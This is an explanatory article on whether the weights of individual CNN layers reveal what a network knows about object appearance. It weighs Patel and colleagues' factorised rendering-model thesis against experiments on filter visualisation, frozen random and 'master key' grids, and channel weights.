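# Why the filters of a single layer do not show what a deep network knows about an object's appearance, and how models that multiply the layers together explain it

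## What is a filter, and what would it mean for a network to store an object's appearance?

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship. The class with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until the scores come out right on a large set of labelled images, so nobody has to write the rules for recognising a cat by hand. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), networks of this kind dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Since 2021 another design, the transformer, has taken over.

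Whatever a trained network has learned about how cats look must be in its weights, because training changes the weights. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Deep Learning*, Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2015) argued that the appearance of a class lies in the product of the weights of all layers, so displaying the weights one layer at a time cannot reveal it. To judge this claim, we need a precise definition of "storing an appearance", which we can get from the simplest classifier.

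### One layer: weights that form a picture

A linear classifier has a single layer. It treats the image as a list of numbers x and computes the class scores as Wx + b, where W is a table of weights with one row per class and b holds one constant per class, called the bias. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by the weight in the same position in that class's row, adds up the products, and then adds the bias. The sum of products is called an inner product.

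Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, work this through for a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat row of W is 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the cat bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The ship score is 60.75 (the slides have 61.95, which omits the bias of −1.2). The dog score is the highest, at 437.9, so the classifier labels the image a dog.

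Each row of W has one weight for every pixel value in the image, so we can reshape the row into an image and look at it. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard practice dataset, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has ten rows of 3,072 weights, one for each class, and each row can be displayed as a small colour picture.

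Such a row is a template, an array the size of the image whose inner product with the image gives the class score. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a set of course notes, describes this as comparing the image with one learned image per class instead of with thousands of training images. Among all inputs of a given length (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the one that scores highest for a class is a positive multiple of that class's template.

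So the claim that a one-layer classifier's weights "store the appearance of a horse" has a plain meaning. The horse weights look something like a horse, and they alone determine the horse template. Apart from the bias, they are the only parameters that affect the horse score.

But the picture is poor. Johnson (2019) notes in *Linear Classifiers* that the horse template has two heads. The course notes attribute this to the training images, in which some horses face left and others right. One template has to serve for both, so it becomes a blend that matches no actual horse.

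### Nuisance variables

A nuisance variable is anything that changes the image but not the class, such as the direction a horse faces. The position of the camera is another. Li and colleagues remark that when a camera filming a cat moves, all the pixels change, but every frame still shows the same cat.

Patel and colleagues build their theory around this variation, which they regard as the main difficulty of perception. They write c for the class and g for the nuisances, meaning everything else that affects the image, such as position, orientation and scale. What counts as a nuisance depends on the task, so position is not one for a program that has to report where the cat is.

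Keeping a separate template for every combination of class and nuisance is an impractical way to avoid the two-headed horse, because there are too many combinations. If an object can appear at 20 horizontal and 20 vertical positions, in 10 sizes and from 12 viewing angles, each class has 48,000 combinations. Ten classes of CIFAR-sized images would then need 480,000 templates and nearly 1.5 billion weights, even without accounting for lighting. A workable classifier has to build its templates from shared parts, and stacking layers is one way to do this.

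### What changes with more layers

The weights of a convolutional layer are arranged in small arrays called filters. In an example from Li and colleagues, a filter for a CIFAR-sized image spans 5 × 5 pixels and 3 colours, so it has 75 weights, plus a bias. The layer slides the filter across the image and, at each position, takes its inner product with the patch underneath. The filter fits at 28 × 28 positions, so the result is a 28 × 28 grid of numbers called a feature map. High values mark the places where the patch resembles the filter. This is again template matching, but the same template is compared with each patch instead of with the whole image.

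A layer has many filters, and each produces one feature map. Six filters give six maps, which the network stacks into a block of 28 × 28 × 6. Each map in the stack is called a channel. Two simple operations usually follow. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. Max-pooling divides each map into small squares and keeps only the largest number in each. In the lecture's example, a map with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4 shrinks to the rows 6 8 and 3 4. Max-pooling has no weights. It removes a little of the nuisance variation in position, because a pattern can often shift by a pixel without changing the output.

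Each further layer does the same with the previous layer's maps. One or more fully connected layers, in which every output has a weight for every input, then turn the last maps into class scores. The final layer is a linear classifier like the one above, with one row of weights per class, but the weights apply to features instead of pixels.

A screen can show a first-layer filter as a tiny colour patch because its three channels are red, green and blue. This no longer works at the second layer. In the Stanford example, that layer has ten filters of 5 × 5 × 6, and the six channels are the outputs of the six first-layer filters rather than colours. Each weight sets how much one of those outputs counts at one position. Patel and colleagues make the same point about deeper channels, which in their account stand for things like the orientation of an edge or whether an eyelid is open. One filter's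 150 weights can still be drawn as six grey squares, but the squares do not depict anything in the image.

A second-layer filter's weights are only loosely tied to pixels. If we double all the weights and the bias of one first-layer filter, and halve every second-layer weight on its channel, the second-layer filters look different, but the network gives exactly the same scores on every image, because the ReLU of a doubled number is double the ReLU. Conversely, if we keep a second-layer filter but replace the six filters below it, the same 150 weights pick out a different pattern of pixels.

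To find out what a second-layer filter matches in the image, one replaces each of its input channels with the first-layer filter that produced it, multiplies by the second-layer weights, and adds up the results. Without pooling, two stacked 5 × 5 filters cover 9 × 9 pixels, so the sum is a 9 × 9 colour patch that one can view. In matrix terms, this means multiplying the two layers' weights. With a ReLU, a single fixed product is not enough, because the ReLU sets the outputs of different filters to zero on different images.

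### The thesis and its wording

In Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk's Deep Rendering Model, a class template becomes an image by passing through a chain of matrices, one per layer, each chosen by nuisance variables. They argue that a convolutional network works backwards through such a chain, from the image to the class. From this they infer, in section 3.2 of their 2015 paper, that a network's class appearance models are "stored in a factorized form across multiple levels of abstraction". In the example above, 20 + 20 + 10 + 12 = 62 reusable transformations would replace 48,000 templates per class.

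The paper draws two conclusions and presents them almost as one. The first is that past attempts to understand what networks store by examining the filters at each layer were "a fruitless exercise", though the sentence cites no particular attempt. The second is that meaningful images of objects come from the "product of all the filters/weights over all layers". According to the paper's summary table, class appearance is implicit in the weights, and one can compute it either by multiplying the weights over all layers or by activity maximisation, a search for the input that most excites a class unit.

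The positive half of the claim does not entail the negative half. Even if a picture needs all the factors, a single factor may still reveal a good deal about it. Someone who knows only that 7 is a factor of a number can rule out most candidates. "Fruitless" is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

Section 3.2 also does not report a test of the recipe. Patel and colleagues refer the reader to their model's equations and to activity-maximisation pictures made by other researchers, but they do not multiply out the weights of a trained network and show the result. At this stage the thesis is a deduction, and its reliability depends on how closely the model matches real networks.

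The conference version, *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* by Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016), keeps the positive half almost word for word and drops the remark about fruitless exercises. The model is now called the Deep Rendering Mixture Model, and networks are said to store class appearance in a "factorized-mixture form". The added word "mixture" makes explicit something already in the 2015 equations: each class has many products of matrices, one for each setting of the nuisance variables. Left-facing and right-facing horses can therefore have separate templates instead of being merged into one with two heads. This also makes the recipe harder to follow, because "the product of all the weights" is incomplete unless the setting is specified.

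It is unclear why the remark was removed, though the reason may simply be lack of space. In the reviews that the conference published, NIPS's *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (2016), one reviewer did find the paper too full. The same reviewer repeats the factorised-mixture claim, so the submitted draft must already have contained it. The reviewer also objects that the paper does not try to check its claim that each layer adds finer detail to the image. On this view, Patel and colleagues had replaced the question of why convolutional networks work so well with the question of what each layer of their own model does.

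### Three things the thesis could mean

In the one-layer classifier, the same row of weights looks like the object, fixes its template and is used to recognise it. In a deeper network, these three roles need not belong to the same weights, so the thesis could mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

The claim could mean that no layer's filters look like the object. For a convolutional network, this is almost guaranteed by the design, because a first-layer filter of 5 × 5 pixels is too small to show a horse and later filters are not made of pixels. It is less obvious for other deep networks. A fully connected network with 100 units in its first layer has 100 rows of 3,072 weights in that layer, which Li and colleagues describe as a bank of whole-image templates. Any of these could resemble a horse, so one has to look at them to find out. Even where the claim is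 true, it is a modest one, because a filter can carry information about an object without looking like it.

Or it could mean that no layer alone determines the object's image. This reading fits the word "factorized" best, and it is probably what Patel and colleagues had in mind. The arithmetic of doubling and halving supports it for the layers above the first, whose weights have no fixed meaning in pixels until one supplies the layers below. But a layer could still become perfectly readable once those lower layers are supplied. This reading also implies that the full product does give a recognisable picture, which one can check only by multiplying out the weights of a trained network.

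The third possible meaning is that recognition needs every layer because what a network has learned about horses is spread over all of them. One way to test this is to replace one layer's learned weights with generic ones and see whether the network still recognises horses. Deleting the layer would prove little, since almost any machine stops working when a part is missing. The network might still recognise horses with the generic weights, because all ten classes share the same first-layer filters and only the last layer has a separate row for each class. If the early filters detect edges and colours for all classes, most of what separates a horse from a deer could be in a few layers, even though a horse's picture would still require the product of all of them.

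## What do the filters of a single layer show, and what do they leave out?

Drawing a layer's filters is one way to start finding out what it has learned, and this works well for the first layer. Fleuret's lecture slides *Looking at parameters* show the first-layer filters of LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The layer has 32 filters of 5 × 5 weights. Because the digit images are grey, the input has one channel and each filter can be drawn as a single grey picture. The pictures look like edges at various angles.

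Fleuret also draws the first-layer filters of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each filter is 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. One matches a round green spot on red, another a dark spot in the top right corner, and another a diagonal red strip on blue. Several match stripes, but none shows an object.

Displaying the filters is much less informative at the second layer. LeNet has 64 filters there, each with one 5 × 5 grid for each of the 32 first-layer channels, so showing them all would take 2,048 grey squares. AlexNet would need 12,288. Fleuret shows a sample and says it is hard to tell what the units do. Georgia Tech's *CS 4803 / 7643* teaches that higher-layer filters can be displayed but are "not that interesting".

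These displays support the weakest version of Patel and colleagues' thesis, which is that no single layer's filters look like an object. They don't settle whether the deeper filters are readable, because they show a filter's weight on channel 17, for example, but not what that channel responds to.

### Drawing a unit through the layers below

In the late 2000s, Honglak Lee and colleagues used an early workaround in their study of deep belief networks, an older kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled images one layer at a time. They drew a second-layer unit as the weighted sum of first-layer filters described earlier.

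If the rows of a matrix W₁ are the first-layer filters and w₂ is a second-layer unit's row of weights, the picture of that unit is w₂W₁. For a third-layer unit with weights w₃, the picture is w₃W₂W₁, a product of three layers. Researchers were therefore using a rough version of Patel and colleagues' remedy, multiplying the layers together, years before the 2015 paper called layer-by-layer inspection fruitless.

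The weighted sum is rough because it leaves out whatever happens between the layers. Take an image with two pixels, p and q, and two first-layer filters, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A second-layer unit adds their outputs with a weight of 1 each. The weighted sum of the filters is (0, 0), a blank picture, which suggests that the unit ignores the image. With a ReLU after the first layer, however, the unit computes max(0, p − q) + max(0, q − p), which is the absolute difference between the pixels. It gives 7 for pixel values (9, 2) or (2, 9), and 0 for two equal pixels, so it detects edges with either direction of contrast. No fixed picture can represent the unit, because the pattern it matches is (1, −1) in some images and (−1, 1) in others.

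Erhan, Bengio and colleagues compared several techniques for interpreting units in higher layers in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). One of them, according to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), was activity maximisation by gradient ascent. A later method, the deconvolutional network, approximately reconstructs a layer's input from its output. All of these methods pass through the lower layers, so by 2015 people who wanted pictures of deep units had largely stopped relying on raw filters.

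### How many units does it take to recognise a class?

Even if a deep filter can't be read as a picture, its unit might still represent one kind of object. Neuroscientists call a brain cell like this a grandmother cell, because it would respond only to one's grandmother. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for such units in AlexNet.

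They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 20 classes, and fed the contents of the boxes to a network trained on ImageNet. They then recorded the outputs of the fifth and last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters. Each filter produces a 6 × 6 map, and they kept only the largest value in each map, so every object was represented by a list of 256 numbers.

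They first tested each filter alone. They ranked all the boxes by the filter's response and computed the average precision, which is high only if the boxes of one class rank highest. A strict cat filter would respond to all cats and nothing else. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had filters that came close.

Then they counted how many filters it takes to recognize a class. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 responses and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. They trained new classifiers on the top one, top two, top three and so on, and recorded how many filters it took to reach 50% and 90% of the score achieved with all 256.

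| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, the median number of filters needed is 10 for half the performance and 40 for nine tenths. The larger counts are coarse because the subsets went from 50 filters to 80 and then to 100. The low count for people may also be misleading, because even a filter that responds at random gets an average precision equal to the class's share of the boxes, and people are by far the most common objects in PASCAL.

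Different classes mostly depend on different filters. Agrawal and colleagues compared the 50 most useful of 256 filters for each pair of classes and found little overlap in general, with more between related classes. Two random sets of 50 would share 19.5% of their filters on average. A class such as "horse" therefore corresponds to a few dozen channels and a set of weights on them.

This experiment shows that the units are not object detectors. But it measures responses, and a fifth-layer response results from five layers of computation, so the experiment can't show which layer's weights made the units as selective as they are.

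Two other measurements in the same paper come closer to that question. One uses a linear classifier, trained on the output of each layer in turn, to identify which objects a PASCAL photograph contains. The mean average precision rises from 24.4% on the first layer to 45.1, 50.5, 54.2 and 65.6% on the next four, and to 72.1 and 74.3% on the two fully connected layers. Objects do not suddenly become recognisable at any single layer, which fits the idea that every layer contributes.

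In the other measurement, Agrawal and colleagues trained the network further on PASCAL and found that the class selectivity of its units changed significantly only in the two fully connected layers, near the top of the network. Object detection was nearly as good when they retrained only those layers (53.3%) as when they retrained the whole network (54.1%). With about three times as much data, the gap widened to 56.0% against 59.2%. So the lower layers were largely reusable for the new task, but adapting them still helped when there was enough data.

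They also found that for naming the objects in a picture, which channels respond matters much more than where they respond. Reducing each fifth-layer map to its largest value lowered the score only from 65.6% to 62.5%. For detection, which requires locating the object, the same step nearly halved the score, from 47.6% to 25.4%.

### Grids and channel weights

The difference between "where" and "which channel" also applies to the weights. A second-layer filter in LeNet is a stack of 32 grids, one for each feature map. The pattern within a grid determines how the filter compares neighbouring positions on that map, and the grid's overall strength and sign determine how much the map counts relative to the others. Researchers call a single grid a spatial filter and the weights across maps channel weights.

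An ordinary convolution learns its spatial grids and how to mix channels together, while a depthwise-separable network splits these into two layers. The first applies a single grid to each channel, and the second, called "pointwise", mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. For a layer with 96 channels in and out and 7 × 7 grids, an ordinary convolution has 451,584 weights. The separable version has 4,704 in the grids and 9,216 in the pointwise layer. Because the two sets of weights are separate, researchers can replace all the grids, still train the pointwise weights, and see what the network loses.

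Earlier evidence suggested that the grids are much alike everywhere. For *CNN Filter DB* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper collected more than 1.4 billion 3 × 3 grids from hundreds of trained networks. They found them "fairly similar" across a wide range of the groups they compared, although the most specialised grids were in the last layers.

### Random grids that never learn

If grids are so alike, perhaps a network doesn't need to learn them. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) tested this in *The Power of Linear Combinations* by leaving every spatial filter at its random starting values throughout training. They trained all other weights, including the pointwise ones, as usual.

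The loss of accuracy depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, networks such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while others such as ResNet-18 lost at least 16. On ImageNet, the first group lost 3.2 to 8.2 points and ResNet-18 lost 35.3. The networks that lost less accuracy have pointwise layers after their spatial ones, but ResNet-18's basic blocks do not.

Convolution is linear, so taking a weighted sum of several filters' outputs gives the same result as convolving once with the weighted sum of the filters. A pointwise layer placed directly after random filters can therefore combine them into new filters.

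To study this in isolation, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial layer with a larger one that had E times as many filters, all random, and added a pointwise layer after it with no ReLU in between. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 variant reached 72.60% accuracy. With frozen random filters and no added pointwise layers, it reached 37.85%. Adding the pointwise layers raised accuracy to 61.28% with E = 1, 71.30% with E = 8, and 72.46% with E = 64. On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet with random filters and E = 128 reached 91.89%, slightly better than the 91.60% of the ordinary version with learned filters.

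The experiment shows that the grids do not have to be trained directly, but its results for large E leave open whether the grids that the network ends up with are generic. A 3 × 3 filter over C channels has 9C weights, so 9C random filters are almost certainly enough to build any such filter as a weighted sum. A layer with equally many inputs and outputs has that many filters when E is at least 9. The network can then reconstruct whatever grids it needs and store them in its pointwise weights.

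The unmodified networks are better evidence on this point because they have fewer random filters, and a ReLU makes these harder to recombine. In these networks, the loss on ImageNet is moderate. Learned filters also matter more as they get larger. In large learned filters, most of the variation is near the centre and the outer weights are almost constant, whereas sums of random filters vary equally everywhere. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the growing gap mainly to this difference in layout, rather than to highly specific patterns.

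### Eight grids for a whole network

Depthwise-separable networks allow a stricter test. Each channel has only one grid, so the pointwise layer can't directly add several grids on the same channel to make a new one.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues divided ImageNet into man-made and natural classes. They trained ConvNeXt Tiny, a depthwise-separable network, on the man-made half, copied its grids into a new network, froze them, and trained everything else on the natural half. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network that learned its own grids. If the grids contained the appearance of man-made classes, accuracy should have been lower. Copying only the grids of the first three layers and repeating them through the rest of the network also gave 86.9%. Shuffling the grids at random across layers gave 86.2%.

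They then moved grids between whole datasets, using a smaller ConvNeXt. A classifier of cat and dog breeds was 9.5 points more accurate with grids learned on photographs of food than with grids learned on the cats and dogs themselves. Moving the pet grids to the food classifier lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points. The food set has about 75,000 training images and the pet set about 4,000, and size explains the general pattern better than subject does. Learning good grids seems to require many images, but they don't have to show the kind of object being classified.

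Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, found that a network needs only about eight different grids to stay accurate. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it, to describe every 7 × 7 grid with a single number between 0 and 1. From 50 evenly spaced values of that number they generated 50 candidate grids. They replaced every grid f in a trained network with the closest match of the form af′ + b, where f′ is a candidate and a and b are a scale and an offset. Then they repeatedly removed the candidate whose removal reduced accuracy least. After a second search around the best ten, accuracy held up until about eight remained.

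With these eight in place and no retraining, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 76.7%. The much larger Huge version, which has 49,632 grids, fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. Eight random grids brought both down to about 0.1%, the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes. This doesn't contradict the success of training with random grids, because a network trained that way can adapt its other weights to them, while here those weights were already fixed.

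The test without retraining is informative because the other weights could not adjust to make up for anything lost when generic grids replaced the learned ones. Retraining would have left open the possibility that the learned grids did contain something about classes and that other weights had learned to supply it instead. The swapped networks kept most of their accuracy without retraining, so the details that the eight grids leave out cannot matter very much to recognition.

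The loss in accuracy nearly disappeared when the networks could adapt. Babaiee and colleagues trained several networks with the eight grids frozen, learning only an offset for each grid. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training and 82.9% when ordinary training followed a long self-supervised warm-up. The frozen grids did much better on the smallest datasets. In a small ConvNeXt, they raised accuracy on Oxford Pets from 36.3% to 66.4%, presumably because a few thousand images are too few to learn good grids from.

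The eight grids are simple. Four compare a position with its neighbour above, below, to the left or to the right. Two are smoother versions of these comparisons, one horizontal and one vertical. One emphasises the centre against its surroundings, and the last is a slight blur. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiassari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced them with grids computed from textbook formulas for smoothing and differentiation, so that no learned pattern remained in the grids. Accuracy was 82.55%, against 82.79% for the ordinary network. The blur accounted for 4,176 of the network's 6,624 grids, or 63%.

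| Network (tested on ImageNet) | Frozen grids | Ordinary accuracy | With frozen grids | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant | Random | 72.60% | 37.85% | Gavrikov and Keuper |
| The same with pointwise layers, E = 64 | Random | 72.60% | 72.46% | Gavrikov and Keuper |
| HorNet Tiny | Eight master key filters | 82.3% | 81.8% | Babaiee and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Eight master key filters | 82.79% | 82.70% | Lindeberg and colleagues |
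| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Eight grids from formulas | 82.79% | 82.55% | Lindeberg and colleagues |

The run with formulas still used some learned information. Lindeberg and colleagues copied the choice of which grid goes to which channel from a fully trained network, and they started the other weights from pretrained values. The shuffling experiment suggests that the amount of learned information was small, since mixing up all the grids across layers lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

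The 6,624 grids of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny contain about 325,000 of the network's more than 28 million weights, so replacing every spatial filter still leaves roughly 99% of the weights trainable.

### What depends on the labels

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, found much the same regularity in VGG-11, an older network with ordinary convolutions. For each layer, they computed the few patterns whose weighted sums best reproduce its grids (the leading eigenvectors of the grids' covariance matrix). From the second layer upwards, these patterns were nearly the same at every depth. They were also the same across grid sizes (3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7) and datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet).

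Guth and Ménard then trained the network on ImageNet with random labels, which meant that the photographs in a class had no appearance in common. The same patterns emerged, slightly distorted, so they can't come from the look of horses or ships.

Guth and Ménard built a simplified network that uses the first five patterns and their negatives as frozen grids and learns only the pointwise weights. The negatives are needed for the same reason as in the two-pixel example above: without them, the ReLU would discard one direction of contrast. They report that this network recovers most of the ordinary network's performance, but they give no accuracy figures, so their result adds little to the numbers in the table. They used the simplified network mainly to make the channel weights comparable.

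Two networks can compute equivalent features but store them in different channels or mixtures of channels, so their channel weights must be aligned before they are compared. To do this, Guth and Ménard ran the same images through both networks and found the rotation A that best maps one network's outputs φ(x) at a given layer to the other's, φ′(x). If φ′(x) ≈ Aφ(x), then a next-layer unit with weights w in the first network matches a unit with weights Aw in the second.

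In the early and middle layers, the main directions of the channel weights were similar even between networks trained on different sets of classes, though the similarity faded with depth. Between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, the similarity was weak throughout, at about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the similarity to a random rotation and 1 is the similarity between two samples from the same distribution. Changing the labels therefore changed the channel weights a lot but the grids very little.

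### Where the class-specific weights must be

A network can recognise 1,000 classes at almost full accuracy with eight fixed grids that would work equally well for any other classes. The weights that distinguish a horse from a deer must therefore be among those that combine channels. These include the weights of the pointwise layers and the final classifier. In an ordinary convolution, they also include the relative strengths and signs of the grids in a filter's stack.

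This also helps to explain why viewers learn so little from the second-layer displays. In LeNet's rows of grey squares, viewers notice the pattern inside each square, which is generic. The useful information is in which squares are strong and which are weak, but viewers can't interpret this without knowing what the channels respond to.

The evidence doesn't establish that the class-specific weights are spread over the channel weights of every layer. When Babaiee and colleagues transferred frozen pointwise weights in the same way as grids, accuracy dropped. But it also dropped when the weights came from a network trained on the same data, from 87.6% to 63.6% on the food photographs. That looks more like a difficulty in training new grids around fixed pointwise weights than proof that those weights are tied to particular classes.

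Another of their results suggests that what a network learns about particular classes can be concentrated in one layer rather than spread evenly. They copied all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, including the channel weights, from the man-made half of ImageNet to the natural half, froze them, and trained only the final classifier. The network kept 92.5% of its accuracy, while smaller ResNets kept considerably less. In the larger network, then, most of what was specific to the new classes fitted into the final classifier, which has one row of weights per class.

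Such a row is a single layer's filter, just like each of LeNet's grey squares. If we knew that one channel responds to manes and another to hooves, we could easily interpret a horse row with large positive weights on both, even though drawing the row as an image would show nothing. The same could be true of a filter in the middle of the network, if we could first find out what its input channels respond to.

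## How can an object's image be built as a product of layers?

Patel and colleagues base their claim about what networks store on a procedure for generating images of objects. They begin with a single layer, then replace it with a chain of layers.

### The shallow model

A one-layer version of the recipe, the Rendering Model, makes an image in five steps:

1. Draw a class c at random, using a fixed probability for each class.
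2. Draw a nuisance g, such as a position or a pose, in the same way.
3. Toss a biased coin to set a switch a to 1 (on) or 0 (off).
4. Look up the template μ(c, g), which is the ideal picture of class c under nuisance g, and multiply it by a.
5. Add a random error to every pixel.

The image equals a μ(c, g) + noise. In the standard case, the noise is Gaussian with the same variance at every pixel. Drawing g independently of c is a simplification, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, because some classes favour certain poses.

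The lookup in step 4 can be arbitrarily complicated. Patel and colleagues suggest that a film studio's graphics software could do it. The model does not relate the template for one nuisance to the template for another, so it amounts to a table with one picture per combination. This is the impractical table of 480,000 templates from the CIFAR example.

The switch makes more sense when we apply the recipe to patches. An image can contain several objects, so each patch gets its own class, nuisance and switch. Patches overlap, so two of them could both render the same pixel. Ideally, turning one patch on would force its neighbours off. But this would make all the switches depend on one another and complicate the mathematics, so Patel and colleagues let each switch turn on or off independently. They call this an approximation to real rendering, and they need it later to obtain the ReLU.

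### Replacing the table with a chain

The deep model computes the template from shared pieces instead of looking it up. Before the noise, its image is

Λ₁(g₁) Λ₂(g₂) ⋯ Λ_L(g_L) μ(c)

- L is the number of levels. Level 1 is next to the image, and level L is the most abstract.
- μ(c) is the abstract template of class c. It is a list of numbers at level L, and they stand for coarse features rather than pixels.
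- g₁ to g_L are the nuisances, one for each level.
- Λ₁ to Λ_L are matrices. Each has one column for every number at its own level and one row for every number at the level below, where level 0 is the image. A different nuisance selects a different matrix.

The multiplication runs from right to left. Λ_L turns the abstract template into a slightly more detailed list, and each later matrix adds more detail until Λ₁ produces the pixels. In Patel and colleagues' example of a face, the top level fixes only whose face it is and its overall pose. The next level adds a left eye, including its position and whether it is open, and lower levels add details such as eyelash length. Each step also adds a list of constants, which the papers usually omit for readability.

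In the 2016 version, Patel and colleagues split each Λ into four factors, TZΓM. Again from right to left:

- M contains the switches. It sets the numbers of all switched-off units to zero.
- Γ is the filter bank. Each of its columns is a small picture of the part that one unit draws.
- Z pads this small picture with zeros until it is as large as the level below.
- T shifts the padded picture to one of four positions: upper left, upper right, lower left or lower right.

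Apart from the constants, only Γ contains learned numbers. M and T hold the random choices, and Z is fixed. Read literally, the formula adds the parts and then shifts the sum, but the definition gives each unit its own shift, so each part has to be shifted before the parts are added.

### An example with four pixels

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels built from two parts, a bar (1, 1) and a dot (1, 0). Either part can appear in the left or right half, so the first layer has four units. To draw a dot on the right, the model pads the filter (1, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0) and shifts it two places to get (0, 0, 1, 0).

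Class A is a bar followed by a dot, and class B is a dot followed by a bar. The second layer has one column of weights for each class:

| First-layer unit | What it draws | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, left | 1 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dot, left | 1 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bar, right | 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dot, right | 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the layers adds up the drawings with these weights. Class A is (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 0), and class B is (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 1).

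Both classes consist of one bar and one dot, so the first-layer filters alone don't distinguish them. The second-layer weights differ between the classes, but they give an image of each class only when multiplied by the filters. If we exchange the two filters, so that the "bar" units produce dots and the "dot" units produce bars, the same second-layer weights give class A the image (1, 0, 1, 1), which used to be class B's.

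However, anyone who knows what the four units draw can tell from class A's column that its image has a bar on the left and a dot on the right. The second layer contains everything that distinguishes the two classes, although drawing either class requires both layers. The example therefore supports the claim that no layer alone determines an object's image, but not the claim that knowledge of the class is spread over all the layers.

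The switches give each class more than one picture. If we turn off the dot on the right, class A's picture becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). If we turn off the bar on the left instead, it becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), and with both off it is blank. The four switches have 16 settings, but class A has only four pictures, including the one with both on, because it doesn't use the other two units. We have to choose a setting before we can multiply the layers.

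In this example, the class determines which half each part goes in, so the switches are the only nuisances. The full model also has shifts, which move each part slightly from the position the class sets.

### Rendering paths

We can also work out each pixel separately. A rendering path starts at the class, passes through one unit at each level and ends at a pixel. Multiplying the weights along the path gives its contribution, and the path is active only if every switch on it is on. According to Patel and colleagues, the value of a pixel x before noise is

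I_x = Σ λ_L a_L ⋯ λ₁ a₁

where the sum runs over all paths to x, and λ and a are the weight and the switch that a path meets at each level. This is just matrix multiplication written out number by number.

Four paths lead from class A to the first pixel in the example, one through each first-layer unit. The path through the left bar contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The path through the left dot contributes 0 × 1 = 0, because class A gives that unit no weight. The two units on the right don't affect the pixel, so the total is 1. Turning off the left bar removes the only nonzero contribution, and the pixel goes dark.

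Larger models have far more paths. Suppose that a model of CIFAR-sized images has four levels with 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 units, counting up from the image, and that every unit connects to every unit in the level below. Then about 17 billion paths (1,024 × 512 × 256 × 128) lead to each pixel. If each switch has a one in ten chance of being on, about 1.7 million of these paths are active on average. A single weight between the second and third levels lies on 131,072 of the paths to any one pixel, and its effect on that pixel depends on all the other weights along those paths.

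### How many weights the chain saves

The number of weights in the shallow model is the number of pixel values, times the number of classes, times the number of settings of each nuisance. For the CIFAR example, this gives the nearly 1.5 billion weights mentioned earlier.

The deep model needs one matrix for each setting at each level, and all classes share these matrices. If levels 1 to 4 handle the example's 20 horizontal positions, 20 vertical positions, 10 sizes and 12 viewing angles, in that order, the model has 62 matrices. The 20 matrices at level 1 have 3,072 × 1,024 weights each, or 62.9 million together. Levels 2, 3 and 4 add 10.5 million, 1.3 million and 0.4 million weights, and the ten abstract templates add 1,280.

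| Model | What it stores | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 480,000 templates | 1,474,560,000 |
| Deep, with levels of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 units | 62 matrices, 10 abstract templates | 75,105,536 |
| Deep, with 3,072 units at every level | 62 matrices, 10 abstract templates | 585,136,128 |

So the deep model is about 20 times smaller if the levels shrink towards the top, but only 2.5 times smaller if they don't. The advantage grows as we add nuisances. Five lighting conditions would make the shallow model five times larger, with 7.4 billion weights. In the deep model, they could be a fifth level with five 128 × 128 matrices, which adds 81,920 weights. Patel and colleagues describe this as an exponential reduction, because the shallow model's size grows with the product of the numbers of settings, while the deep model's grows with their sum.

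Their 2015 paper uses a different formula to count the deep model's weights, which gives only 348,160 for the shrinking levels. That formula counts one number per unit for each class and setting, where the equation has a full matrix. The table uses the 2016 formula, which fits the equation better.

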